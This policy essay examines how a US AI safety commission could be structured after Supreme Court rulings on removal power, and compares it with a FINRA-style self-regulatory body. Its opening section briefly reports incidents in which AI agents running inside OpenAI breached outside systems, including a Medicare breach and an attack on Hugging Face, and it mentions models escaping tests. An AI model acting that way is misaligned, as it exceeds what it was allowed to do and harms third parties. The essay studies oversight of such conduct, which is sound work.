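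### Models that are hard to reach

In both incidents the agents were running inside OpenAI's operations, and the most capable model in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. A regulator that examined models only at release would have had no reason to look at either incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, which is too slow for an agent that can finish in 13 hours. A commission would need to know which unreleased models were running, what they could connect to and who was watching them. It would also need the power to require companies to keep logs, because OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August only by searching old records.

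Even with logs, a victim may not know whose agent attacked it. Two members of Congress have announced a Stop Rogue AI Act that would have NIST develop ways to track agents and verify who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. This would help with accidents like OpenAI's, but criminals would remove any identifying labels from their agents.

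Once a developer has published a model's weights online, a suspension order can bind the developer and the websites that host the files, but not everyone who has copied them. Requiring the company to be able to shut down its systems doesn't help either, because the copies run on other people's computers. The commission therefore has to act before publication, by requiring tests and perhaps delaying the release. A delay would give defenders some time to repair the software that a new model can break. Acting before publication would raise further legal questions, and Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

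A commission could enforce its rules against foreign developers that want American customers. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that operates in interstate or foreign commerce, and a commission could fine a foreign company's American subsidiary or bar its product from the market. The European AI Office relies on the same kind of pressure against American companies. This pressure works poorly against a developer that has no office in the country and gives its weights away. Foreign models would be the strongest reason for an American commission to cooperate with other governments, because strict domestic rules could otherwise push some users to models that the commission can't inspect.

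OpenAI sent Kwon to Australia's parliamentary inquiry and apologized, and the Australian government began to consider whether the agent had broken the country's law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. But the engineers, the logs and the model were in the United States. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. An American commission with access to the company's records could have made sure those warnings went out promptly, and Congress could require the commission to pass them on to the governments concerned.

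## Who would hold the commission to account, and could it be independent?

A commission that could take a product worth billions of dollars off the market would have to answer to somebody. Elected politicians who controlled it could use it to punish companies they disliked, or tell it to overlook a danger until after an election. But if it answered to nobody, voters couldn't correct it when it was timid or wrong. For more than a century, Congress dealt with this by letting the president choose commissioners but not dismiss them over policy. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held this arrangement unconstitutional at the FTC, and the ruling almost certainly covers an AI commission with similar powers.

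### The case of William Humphrey

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The 1935 case concerned William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to replace with someone friendlier to the New Deal. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt fired him without alleging any of these. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

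The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had said that a president could fire a postmaster at will, so the justices had to explain why a commissioner was different. They said the FTC held no part of the executive power. In their view, it helped Congress by writing reports and the courts by recommending antitrust remedies. They called its cases against companies partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial".

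Humphrey was an odd example of government by experts. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and wrote a separate opinion, describes him as a former congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. Removal protection protected such a commissioner's job but did not ensure that he knew the subject.

### Why the Court changed its mind

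In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 precedent. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a president. A president can't carry out every law alone and so needs subordinates, who use the president's power rather than their own. Roberts concluded that the president must be able to fire them. He also cited the First Congress, which debated the question in 1789 when it created the first departments. On his reading, it accepted that the power to remove officials came from the Constitution, not from Congress.

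Roberts then asked whether the FTC exercises executive power. He noted that it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and sues companies in federal court, where it has won penalties in the billions of dollars. He counted all of these as executive, which left no basis for the claim that the FTC merely assists Congress and the courts.

The majority also argued that presidential control makes an agency more accountable to voters, who know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote accordingly. Roberts wrote that removal protection insulates independent agencies from the president but not from politics, because commissioners who don't fear the White House tend to defer to the members of Congress who control their budget.

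Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution never mentions removal and that accountability to the president is only one of the values it protects, along with stable government and impartial administration. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could fire a commissioner who neglected the job. Its priorities had changed with every recent administration. She thought Congress and the president should settle how much independence an agency needs, as they had done for 140 years.

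Her evidence about the FTC's changing priorities undermines the picture of a "headless fourth branch" that no elected official can steer, but it also suggests that removal protection never produced the neutral expertise Landis had hoped for. Its narrower effect was that two commissioners from the opposing party could stay, read the files and publish a dissent when they thought the majority was doing a company a favor. That would be valuable at an AI commission, which would hold secrets that few outsiders could check.

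### What the ruling means for an AI commission

A body that wrote safety rules, decided cases and sued developers would have all the powers the majority called executive. Roberts didn't list licensing, but he wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and refusing a license surely counts. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling "almost certainly" ends removal protection at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission too. Sotomayor adds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

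If Congress gave AI commissioners the old protection against removal anyway, courts would probably strike out that clause and leave the commission standing. They have usually done so in removal cases, though the majority didn't decide the point for the FTC. The president would then control a powerful agency that Congress had voted to make independent. Gorsuch worries about this outcome. He points out that a president would probably veto any later attempt to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to retrieve what it had given away by a simple majority.

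Gorsuch also describes how a president could use several agencies together against one business. A company might survive an investigation by one regulator, but not if a second also issued a new rule and a third prosecuted it. As an example of how such pressure starts, he cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objected in 2025 to a late-night host's remarks and told broadcasters they could act "the easy way or the hard way". An AI commission that licensed models could apply the same pressure to a developer whose chatbot criticized the president, or to one that refused a military contract.

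The FTC offers an early indication of what follows the ruling. Branch (2026) points out in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the agency's proposed policy statement on overriding state AI laws came out within days of the ruling and closely tracks the administration's AI agenda. The ruling alone can't explain the statement, because the two remaining commissioners were Republicans who might have supported it anyway, but no Democrat remained to write a dissent.

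### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump had tried to remove her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held by 5 to 4 that the president may remove a governor only for cause and must first give her notice and a chance to respond. The lower courts still have to decide whether the allegations are true and serious enough to justify removal.

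Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both were mostly private and largely free of presidential control. He reasoned that the founders had wanted to keep politics out of the currency and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* predicts that historians will find his account superficial. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning shouldn't protect agencies that deal with nuclear power or dangerous products.

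An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception. The Court gives most weight to what the earliest Congresses did, and they created nothing that resembles a safety regulator for a new technology. The nearest old parallel is probably federal steamboat inspection, but that began in 1838, half a century after the first Congress. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts named courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of bodies outside the president's control, but no ordinary regulatory agency. The votes look just as unpromising, because an AI commission would need the three *Slaughter* dissenters as well as both Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the only justices in the majority in both cases.

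If Congress made the Federal Reserve responsible for AI safety, it might endanger the Fed's independence without securing the AI regulator's. The exception that protects the Fed's independence rests on its role in monetary policy, and Justice Sotomayor has already asked what happens to that exception when Congress gives the Fed unrelated functions.

### What Congress can still write into the statute

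Congress can still create a commission with several members, staggered terms and limits on how many belong to one party. It can require that some members have experience in computer security or machine learning, and the Senate can reject nominees who don't. But these rules only affect who is appointed. The president can now fire a commissioner partway through a seven-year term, and he can defeat a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

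The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests two rules that would make such firings less useful. One is a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before the commission can act. The other is a supermajority requirement high enough that at least one member of the minority party must vote in favor. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. If the president fires the other two, the remaining three cannot act until the Senate confirms a replacement.

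That would restrain a president who wanted to use the commission against a company, but help one who wanted it to do nothing. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed one member, and it couldn't decide cases for most of that year. A safety regulator is especially exposed to this tactic, because developers could carry on while it was unable to act. A two-year limit on temporary orders would make the problem worse, since a president could break the quorum and wait for the orders to lapse.

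Congress could solve much of this by treating different decisions differently:

- Existing safety requirements, including temporary orders, would stay in force for as long as the commission lacked a quorum.
- Repealing a core safeguard would take four votes, while adopting a rule would take three.
- The chair alone could order a ten-day suspension of a dangerous model.

The four-vote rule would make a bad requirement hard to remove, which is a problem in a field that changes this fast. Congress should therefore limit the rule to a few lasting duties, such as reporting escapes and keeping logs. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would accept a voting rule that favors regulation. The Congressional Research Service says the Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply to agencies generally, but the four-vote rule would apply to a single agency.

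### Protecting the staff

The commissioners would depend on perhaps a hundred engineers to tell them what a model can do. If a president could fire those engineers for an unwelcome finding, the commission would soon stop reporting unwelcome findings. Civil-service law gives ordinary federal employees considerable protection against dismissal, but that protection doesn't cover jobs of a "policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character".

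In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management published a rule that uses this exception to create a category of employee called Schedule Policy/Career. The rule took effect in March, and unions have challenged it in court. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch cites it as a tool presidents can use to control agency staff, and says it extends the exception to "tens of thousands" of additional positions, in both independent and ordinary agencies. An engineer who decides which tests a model must pass could plausibly count as making policy.

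The ruling leaves civil servants' protection from removal in doubt. In the ABA Journal, the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger called its language "extraordinarily broad" and noted that the majority made no exception for them. At the hearing, the government conceded that its reasoning also applied to lower-ranking officers and perhaps to career employees. But an 1886 precedent, which the Court hasn't overruled, lets Congress protect lower officers whom a department head appoints. The ruling may even help commission staff in one respect, because in 2010 the Court objected to protecting both an official and that official's supervisor from removal. Now that commissioners can be removed at will, that objection would not apply to the staff they supervise.

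Congress could state in the commission's statute that evaluators, inspectors and incident analysts don't make policy, and that nobody may fire them over a technical finding. A president could still fire the commissioners and appoint others who ignored the staff. But the new commissioners would have to overrule a written finding, and a court reviewing their decision could read that finding.

### What judges would ask of a safety rule

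Courts control an agency mostly by asking whether Congress gave it the power it has used. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron* deference, concerned a federal agency that had required herring boats to carry observers who checked the catch, and to pay for them. The statute allowed observers but didn't clearly require herring boats to pay for them. The Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

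An AI commission could easily end up in the same position if it stationed inspectors at developers and charged the companies for them. If Congress explicitly delegates the question to the agency, the judge checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency that claims an extraordinary power to show clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a plan for cutting carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this phrase was too vague to authorize such a large change. A court could likewise reject a licensing system that an AI commission based on a general duty to promote safety.

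| What the commission wants to do | Wording that invites a lawsuit | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Station inspectors at a developer's expense | Power to "monitor compliance" | Power to place inspectors at covered developers and charge them the cost |
| Forbid a release until the developer passes tests | Duty to "promote safe AI" | Power to prohibit training, internal use or release until the developer meets stated conditions |
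| Treat an escape from a test as a "loss of control" | The phrase with no definition | The phrase, plus power to define it by rule, including for cases where nobody is hurt |
| Cover a cheap but dangerous model | "Frontier model" with a fixed threshold | Power to raise or lower the threshold according to listed criteria |

A clearly worded statute could still be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from delegating its power to make law. The Supreme Court has rarely used the doctrine to strike down a statute, but Justice Gorsuch wants it to do so more often now that presidents control the agencies. A clause letting the commission "prohibit any AI activity it considers unsafe" would be clear but vulnerable to such a challenge. Congress would do better to list the commission's powers, the dangers they are meant to address and the companies they cover.

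Judges also require regulators to give reasons for their decisions, which can protect a commission's work from the president. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court threw out the repeal because the regulator hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. *Slaughter* doesn't change this. A president could fire every AI commissioner, but the replacements couldn't lawfully repeal a containment rule simply because he disliked it. They would have to seek comments, answer the evidence behind the old rule and defend the repeal in court.

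They could, however, stop enforcing the rule. The majority in *Slaughter* repeats that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violations, and judges rarely interfere with such choices. Congress could set deadlines for particular decisions, since a court can order an agency to take an action the law requires. It could also let state attorneys general, whom a president can't fire, enforce the federal rules, as the FRONTIER Act would.

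### Control by Congress and the public

Congress can cut a commission's budget, call its members to hearings and refuse to confirm new ones. A yearly appropriation gives Congress regular influence, but also gives the industry a yearly opportunity to lobby for a smaller regulator. A levy on companies would weaken both Congress's influence and the industry's, but it wouldn't protect the commission from its own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from Congress, and in February 2025 its acting director, who also ran the White House budget office, declined to request any more. An AI commission should therefore receive its levy automatically, and Congress could require it to spend a minimum share on testing and inspections.

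Many agencies also have an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct from inside. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without doing so, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress. It could check whether the commission answers incident reports on time and whether companies with friends in the White House get easier terms.

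The public can hold the commission to account most directly by commenting on a rule before it is final. Comments create a record, so a company or research group that pointed out a flaw can later show a judge that the commission ignored it. This works only if people can see the evidence. If the commission said that a model helps with a biological weapon but that it couldn't explain how, outsiders couldn't tell a real danger from a pretext. The government faced this problem when it defended the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. It gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without relying on that evidence.

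An AI commission would often have less public evidence to rely on. Congress could require it to publish an unclassified summary of each secret finding and to show the full version to a few lawyers with security clearances, who would argue the other side before the judge. The intelligence committees already receive classified briefings and could get the same files. These reviewers would catch a finding with no evidence behind it, but few lawyers or members of Congress could spot a subtle technical error, so GAO should have some cleared engineers as well.

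### Separating findings from decisions

Writers on AI regulation disagree about what to do under these conditions. Mukunda argues that AI needs an apolitical agency and that one is now nearly impossible. Gadinis rejects an agency, and Freedman proposes separating technical findings from political decisions. The majority in *Slaughter* would see much less of a problem, because in its view presidential control is what makes regulators accountable.

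The majority's view works best for questions of value, such as how much risk to accept. But it assumes voters can tell what the president did. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, an official denied that the company had needed permission, so it wasn't clear whom to blame. A second-term president also can't run again. And voters would have particular trouble judging a safety regulator, because they can't tell a catastrophe it prevented from one that was never going to happen.

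The ruling gives Gadinis's position some support, since a new agency would add to the president's power over AI companies. But the president has such power already. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market using export law, with no AI statute and no published findings. Doing without an agency leaves that kind of improvised control in place. (A supervised private body is another possible route to independence, though the agency above it would still answer to the president.)

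Mukunda is right that Congress can't recreate the old FTC for AI, but it may be able to protect part of the work, and Freedman's division suggests which part. Suppose one office tests a model and reports that it can break into a well-defended company network in 30 percent of attempts, and that the developer's filter stops most but not all of the known ways to make it try. A political official who then decides whether the model may go on sale can still approve it, but can't claim that the danger is imaginary.

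*Slaughter* leaves more room for a testing office that reports to Congress than for an independent regulator. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The testing office might therefore keep its removal protection, but it couldn't make the final decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the head of GAO calculated budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. A statute that automatically banned a model whenever the testing office reported a danger would probably fail for the same reason. Congress could instead require the official to answer each finding in public within, say, 14 days.

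The testing office would also need access to the models. Congress can subpoena information for its own use, but a standing right to enter every developer's laboratory looks more like law enforcement, which belongs to the executive. The statute could avoid a dispute over that power by having the regulator collect the models and logs and share them with the office.

Findings can't be fully separated from decisions, because somebody has to choose which dangers to test for and how much uncertainty to tolerate, and those choices affect the result. An office outside the president's control can also face political pressure. Congress had its own expert body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority stopped its funding. Still, a duty to publish would have made a difference in June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its assessments.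 It would be much harder to block publication by an office that was outside the executive branch and had several years of funding and a legal duty to report.

### States and other countries

*Slaughter* concerns the part of the US Constitution that gives the president executive power, so it doesn't apply to state officials. California's constitution provides for a Public Utilities Commission whose five members serve staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove one, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. California could set up an AI commission on the same model, with authority over developers that do business in the state. The commission would have no access to federal intelligence. Congress could also override its rules, so anyone who values independence has another reason to oppose broad preemption.

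The EU's treaties forbid members of the European Commission to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. These rules give the AI Office some protection, but it answers to politicians who also negotiate trade with Washington and might hesitate to fine an American company. Britain's AISI has less formal independence because it is part of a government department.

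Legal protection abroad can also be weaker than it looks. In January 2025 the chairman of Britain's competition regulator, which is formally independent, stepped down after ministers decided he wasn't doing enough for economic growth.

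## Would companies capture the commission, and would a supervised private body do better?

Protecting a commission from the president would achieve little if the companies it regulated controlled it instead. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve its industry rather than the public. Several proposals from 2026 would openly give the companies a role in a private body that writes the rules under a government agency's supervision. Others would license private assessors to examine developers and leave the decisions to government.

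### How an industry captures its regulator

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually seek regulation and get it on terms that suit them, often because it keeps out competitors. When Stigler wrote, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. A company has a great deal to gain from a favorable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to notice.

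Suppose a commission is deciding whether to require the $5 billion precaution from the earlier liability example, which would reduce expected harm by $8 billion. A developer that defeats the rule saves $5 billion, so it has reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists. If the reduction in harm were spread evenly over 340 million Americans, it would be worth about $24 to each, and few people would study a draft rule on model testing for that amount.

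Companies also have influence because they hold the information regulators need. Officials who have to ask a developer what its tests found, or how much a safeguard would slow its work, may come to see the problem as the developer does, even if nobody lies to them. Job moves have a similar effect. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions. Such moves are already common in AI policy. The chief technology officer of Britain's AISI came from OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the legal scholar who wrote about Landis's dilemmas, is now Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

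*The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, describes how the railroads won over the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory commission. Farmers and merchants supported the commission at first, but their interest faded. It still needed allies to back it in Congress, and the railroads took over that role. They praised it, campaigned to widen its powers and defended its independence. In return, Huntington argued, it approved higher rates and protected them from competition by trucks and barges. He wanted to abolish it as an independent agency, and Congress did so in 1995.

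The railroads' enthusiasm for an independent Interstate Commerce Commission complicates the case for making a commission independent of the president. A commissioner who doesn't answer to the president may depend more on the industry, whereas a president also has to consider truckers, farmers and voters.

### How strong is the evidence?

Carpenter and Moss (2014) reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars often assert capture without proving it. They would ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused that shift. A rule that pleases companies isn't enough to prove capture, because such rules sometimes serve the public too.

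Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied 40 federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* and found that agencies tended to change their drafts in the direction business commenters wanted. This could be capture, or the businesses could have spotted real mistakes, as developers would in the earlier example of a ban on internet connections during tests.

The evidence on regulators who leave for industry is mixed too. DeHaan et al. (2015) studied SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC. On average, these lawyers had enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps because a tough record impressed future employers. But those who went to defense firms in Washington had been more lenient. A waiting period before a former inspector can join a developer would still be sensible, but a lifetime ban would shrink an already small pool of recruits for an uncertain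 benefit.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulator, from weak capture, where the regulator does less good than it should but is still worth having. An AI commission that gave in to industry on testing schedules but still made developers fix leaky sandboxes would be weakly captured, and the right response would be to repair it.

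Their book examines several remedies, including paying advocates to represent consumers before insurance regulators. An AI commission could likewise use part of its levy to fund a public advocate with a few engineers and the right to see confidential evidence. The advocate could then challenge a developer's claim that a safeguard was impractical, which members of the public couldn't do. It would also help if commissioners disclosed their meetings with companies.

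### What companies want from AI rules

AI companies could capture a commission by persuading it to do very little. The largest could instead persuade it to adopt rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

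The lobbying record gives more support to the first worry. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that David Sacks persuaded President Trump in May to scrap an order for an extended government review of AI models. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version. OpenAI executive Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organizations affiliated with him, and chief executives often call the president directly. This doesn't prove that a donation bought a decision, and Carpenter and Moss's standard would require more evidence. But a commission whose members the president can fire would be exposed to pressure from the same calls.

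The companies are also divided, which offers some protection against capture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each proposed federal rules, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia have urged Trump to regulate lightly. Eastland and Cook reported that Wall Street firms want to limit the cyber risks that AI creates for banks. Banks have money, technical staff and access to politicians, so they could resist a weak rule far more effectively than individual voters. They have a less obvious interest in rules on biological weapons or deceptive models.

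### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit self-regulatory organization (SRO) that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its legal basis is a 1938 statute that let brokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC's supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. Members fund FINRA through fees, so it doesn't need an annual appropriation from Congress.

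Thomas, whose plan for an AI body follows FINRA's model, says FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a FINRA member. To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and normally has at most 240 days to decide. An approved rule binds every member. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

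If FINRA's staff accuse a broker of breaking a rule, a hearing panel decides the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The broker can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### How well has it performed?

The most instructive failure was at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded stocks on Nasdaq, the market NASD ran. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over NASD and that NASD had failed to enforce its rules. NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better surveillance and to give at least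 half its board seats to people outside the industry.

The episode supports both sides of the argument. The members captured the private body, and two academics had to expose the problem. But the SEC then had the authority to investigate the body and force changes to its board, authority it would not have had over a voluntary association.

FINRA later missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although NASD had examined his brokerage firm for years and he had held senior positions there. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found missed opportunities in that case and in Allen Stanford's similar fraud. The SEC's examiners worked for a public agency, but they also lacked the skill to recognize Madoff's fraud. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years and had investigated them incompetently.

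Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records to measure more ordinary wrongdoing in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 percent found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA collects and publishes useful records but often lets repeat offenders continue. The study doesn't compare FINRA with a government-run regulator, so it can't show that a commission would have been stricter.

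FINRA's clearest advantage is capacity. SEC staff reported in 2011 that they had examined only about 9 percent of registered investment advisers, which have no self-regulatory organization, in the previous fiscal year. FINRA and the SEC together examined roughly half of brokerage firms in a year. But capacity matters much less for AI, because a commission with a hundred engineers could examine all of the five to ten frontier developers.

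Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, raised a different objection in a 2015 Mercatus Center paper, arguing that FINRA had become neither real self-regulation, since its members had lost much of their control, nor a proper public agency, since it escaped most of the openness rules that bind public agencies. Adding public governors reduces the risk of capture, but it doesn't determine who can vote them out.

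### The plans of Google, Hassabis and Thomas

In June 2026 Google published a white paper proposing a FINRA-style body for frontier AI, called a FARO. The body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities before release, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to sell a model in the United States. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

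Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in his own name on July 14. He wanted a board of independent technical experts that would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on the tests. The body would vet models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", so that the body could pay for top talent and large amounts of computing power (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

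Neither plan explains in much detail who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that refused to obey. Thomas tries to fill those gaps. Every company that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have to join the SRO. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules but could not vote or hold board seats. Its staff would audit training, internal use and monitoring after release, and even models used only inside a company would have to pass safety tests. An expanded CAISI, separated from NIST, would approve the rules and control the membership threshold. It could also suspend a model or impose large fines, leaving minor penalties to the SRO.

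Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three and terms longer than four years, and only the board could remove them. He also wants developers' safety officers to form a standing committee with a direct line to the board. Officers who approve certain evaluations might need a license from the SRO, which they could take to another employer. Licensing is a good idea under any kind of regulator, because an engineer who could lose a license has a reason to refuse to sign a misleading report.

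Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is less convincing. A candidate would need majority support from the sitting independent governors and also from the industry governors. He wants governors whom companies respect, but the industry vote would let companies block anyone they thought too strict.

The small number of developers creates another problem. Thomas would have member companies elect the industry governors so that no single firm controls a seat. FINRA can reserve seats for small, medium and large firms because it has thousands of members. But if an AI body had five members with one vote each, any three could win every industry seat. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the leading American laboratories, has already accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Despite his commercial interest, the voting example supports his concern.

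### What became of the Treasury plan

In July the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a new AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Technology and financial companies would help set its standards. Eastland and Cook reported that officials had not settled its funding, its tests or the SEC's exact role. By September the law professor Stavros Gadinis was describing Treasury's version of the regulator as reporting to a Treasury official.

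The administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By August 28 progress had reportedly stalled, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*. Hindustan Times reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had each told Trump they objected. They worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July. Trump did not agree to set up the organization.

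Bessent himself later told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

On September 15 OpenAI said it was still working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Members of a purely voluntary body could break antitrust law if they agreed to delay their products. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with an antitrust exemption, and allow only companies that follow the resulting standards to sell to the government. Congress would still have to make membership compulsory.

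The administration chose the White House Accord instead. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to carry out a review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unlike FINRA, the Accord has no common binding rules, no supervisor that can change them and no penalties for breaking them. The government's Super Intelligence Force, created on October 4, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

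### How much power can a private body have?

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later, it accepted a revised system in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. Under this rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help regulate, but a government agency has to keep the final say.

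Courts have recently disagreed about how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, with the FTC checking only whether they were consistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the rules itself, and the Fifth Circuit accepted the revised rulemaking process in 2024. But it rejected the authority's power to investigate and punish people, because the FTC could step in only at the end of the enforcement process. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

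In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company calculates what telephone carriers owe to a federal subsidy fund. The Court stressed that the company only makes proposals and the Federal Communications Commission decides.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would put the firm out of business, so a review afterward might come too late. An AI body that ordered a developer to stop using its main model would probably face the same objection. Thomas's plan to leave suspensions to the supervising agency is therefore prudent, but it means that an emergency order would come from an official whom the president can fire.

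Congress could try to strengthen public control by letting the supervising agency appoint the SRO's board. But if government permanently controls most appointments, courts may treat the SRO as part of the government, as they do the board that inspects American auditors. Board members could then lose the protection from the president that makes an SRO attractive. Thomas's compromise, in which the agency can veto new board members but not choose or dismiss them, probably avoids this problem.

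The board would have only some of the independence he hopes for. A president couldn't fire the board for publishing an unwelcome finding, but could have the supervising agency reject the board's next rule, because the Constitution requires the agency to have final authority.

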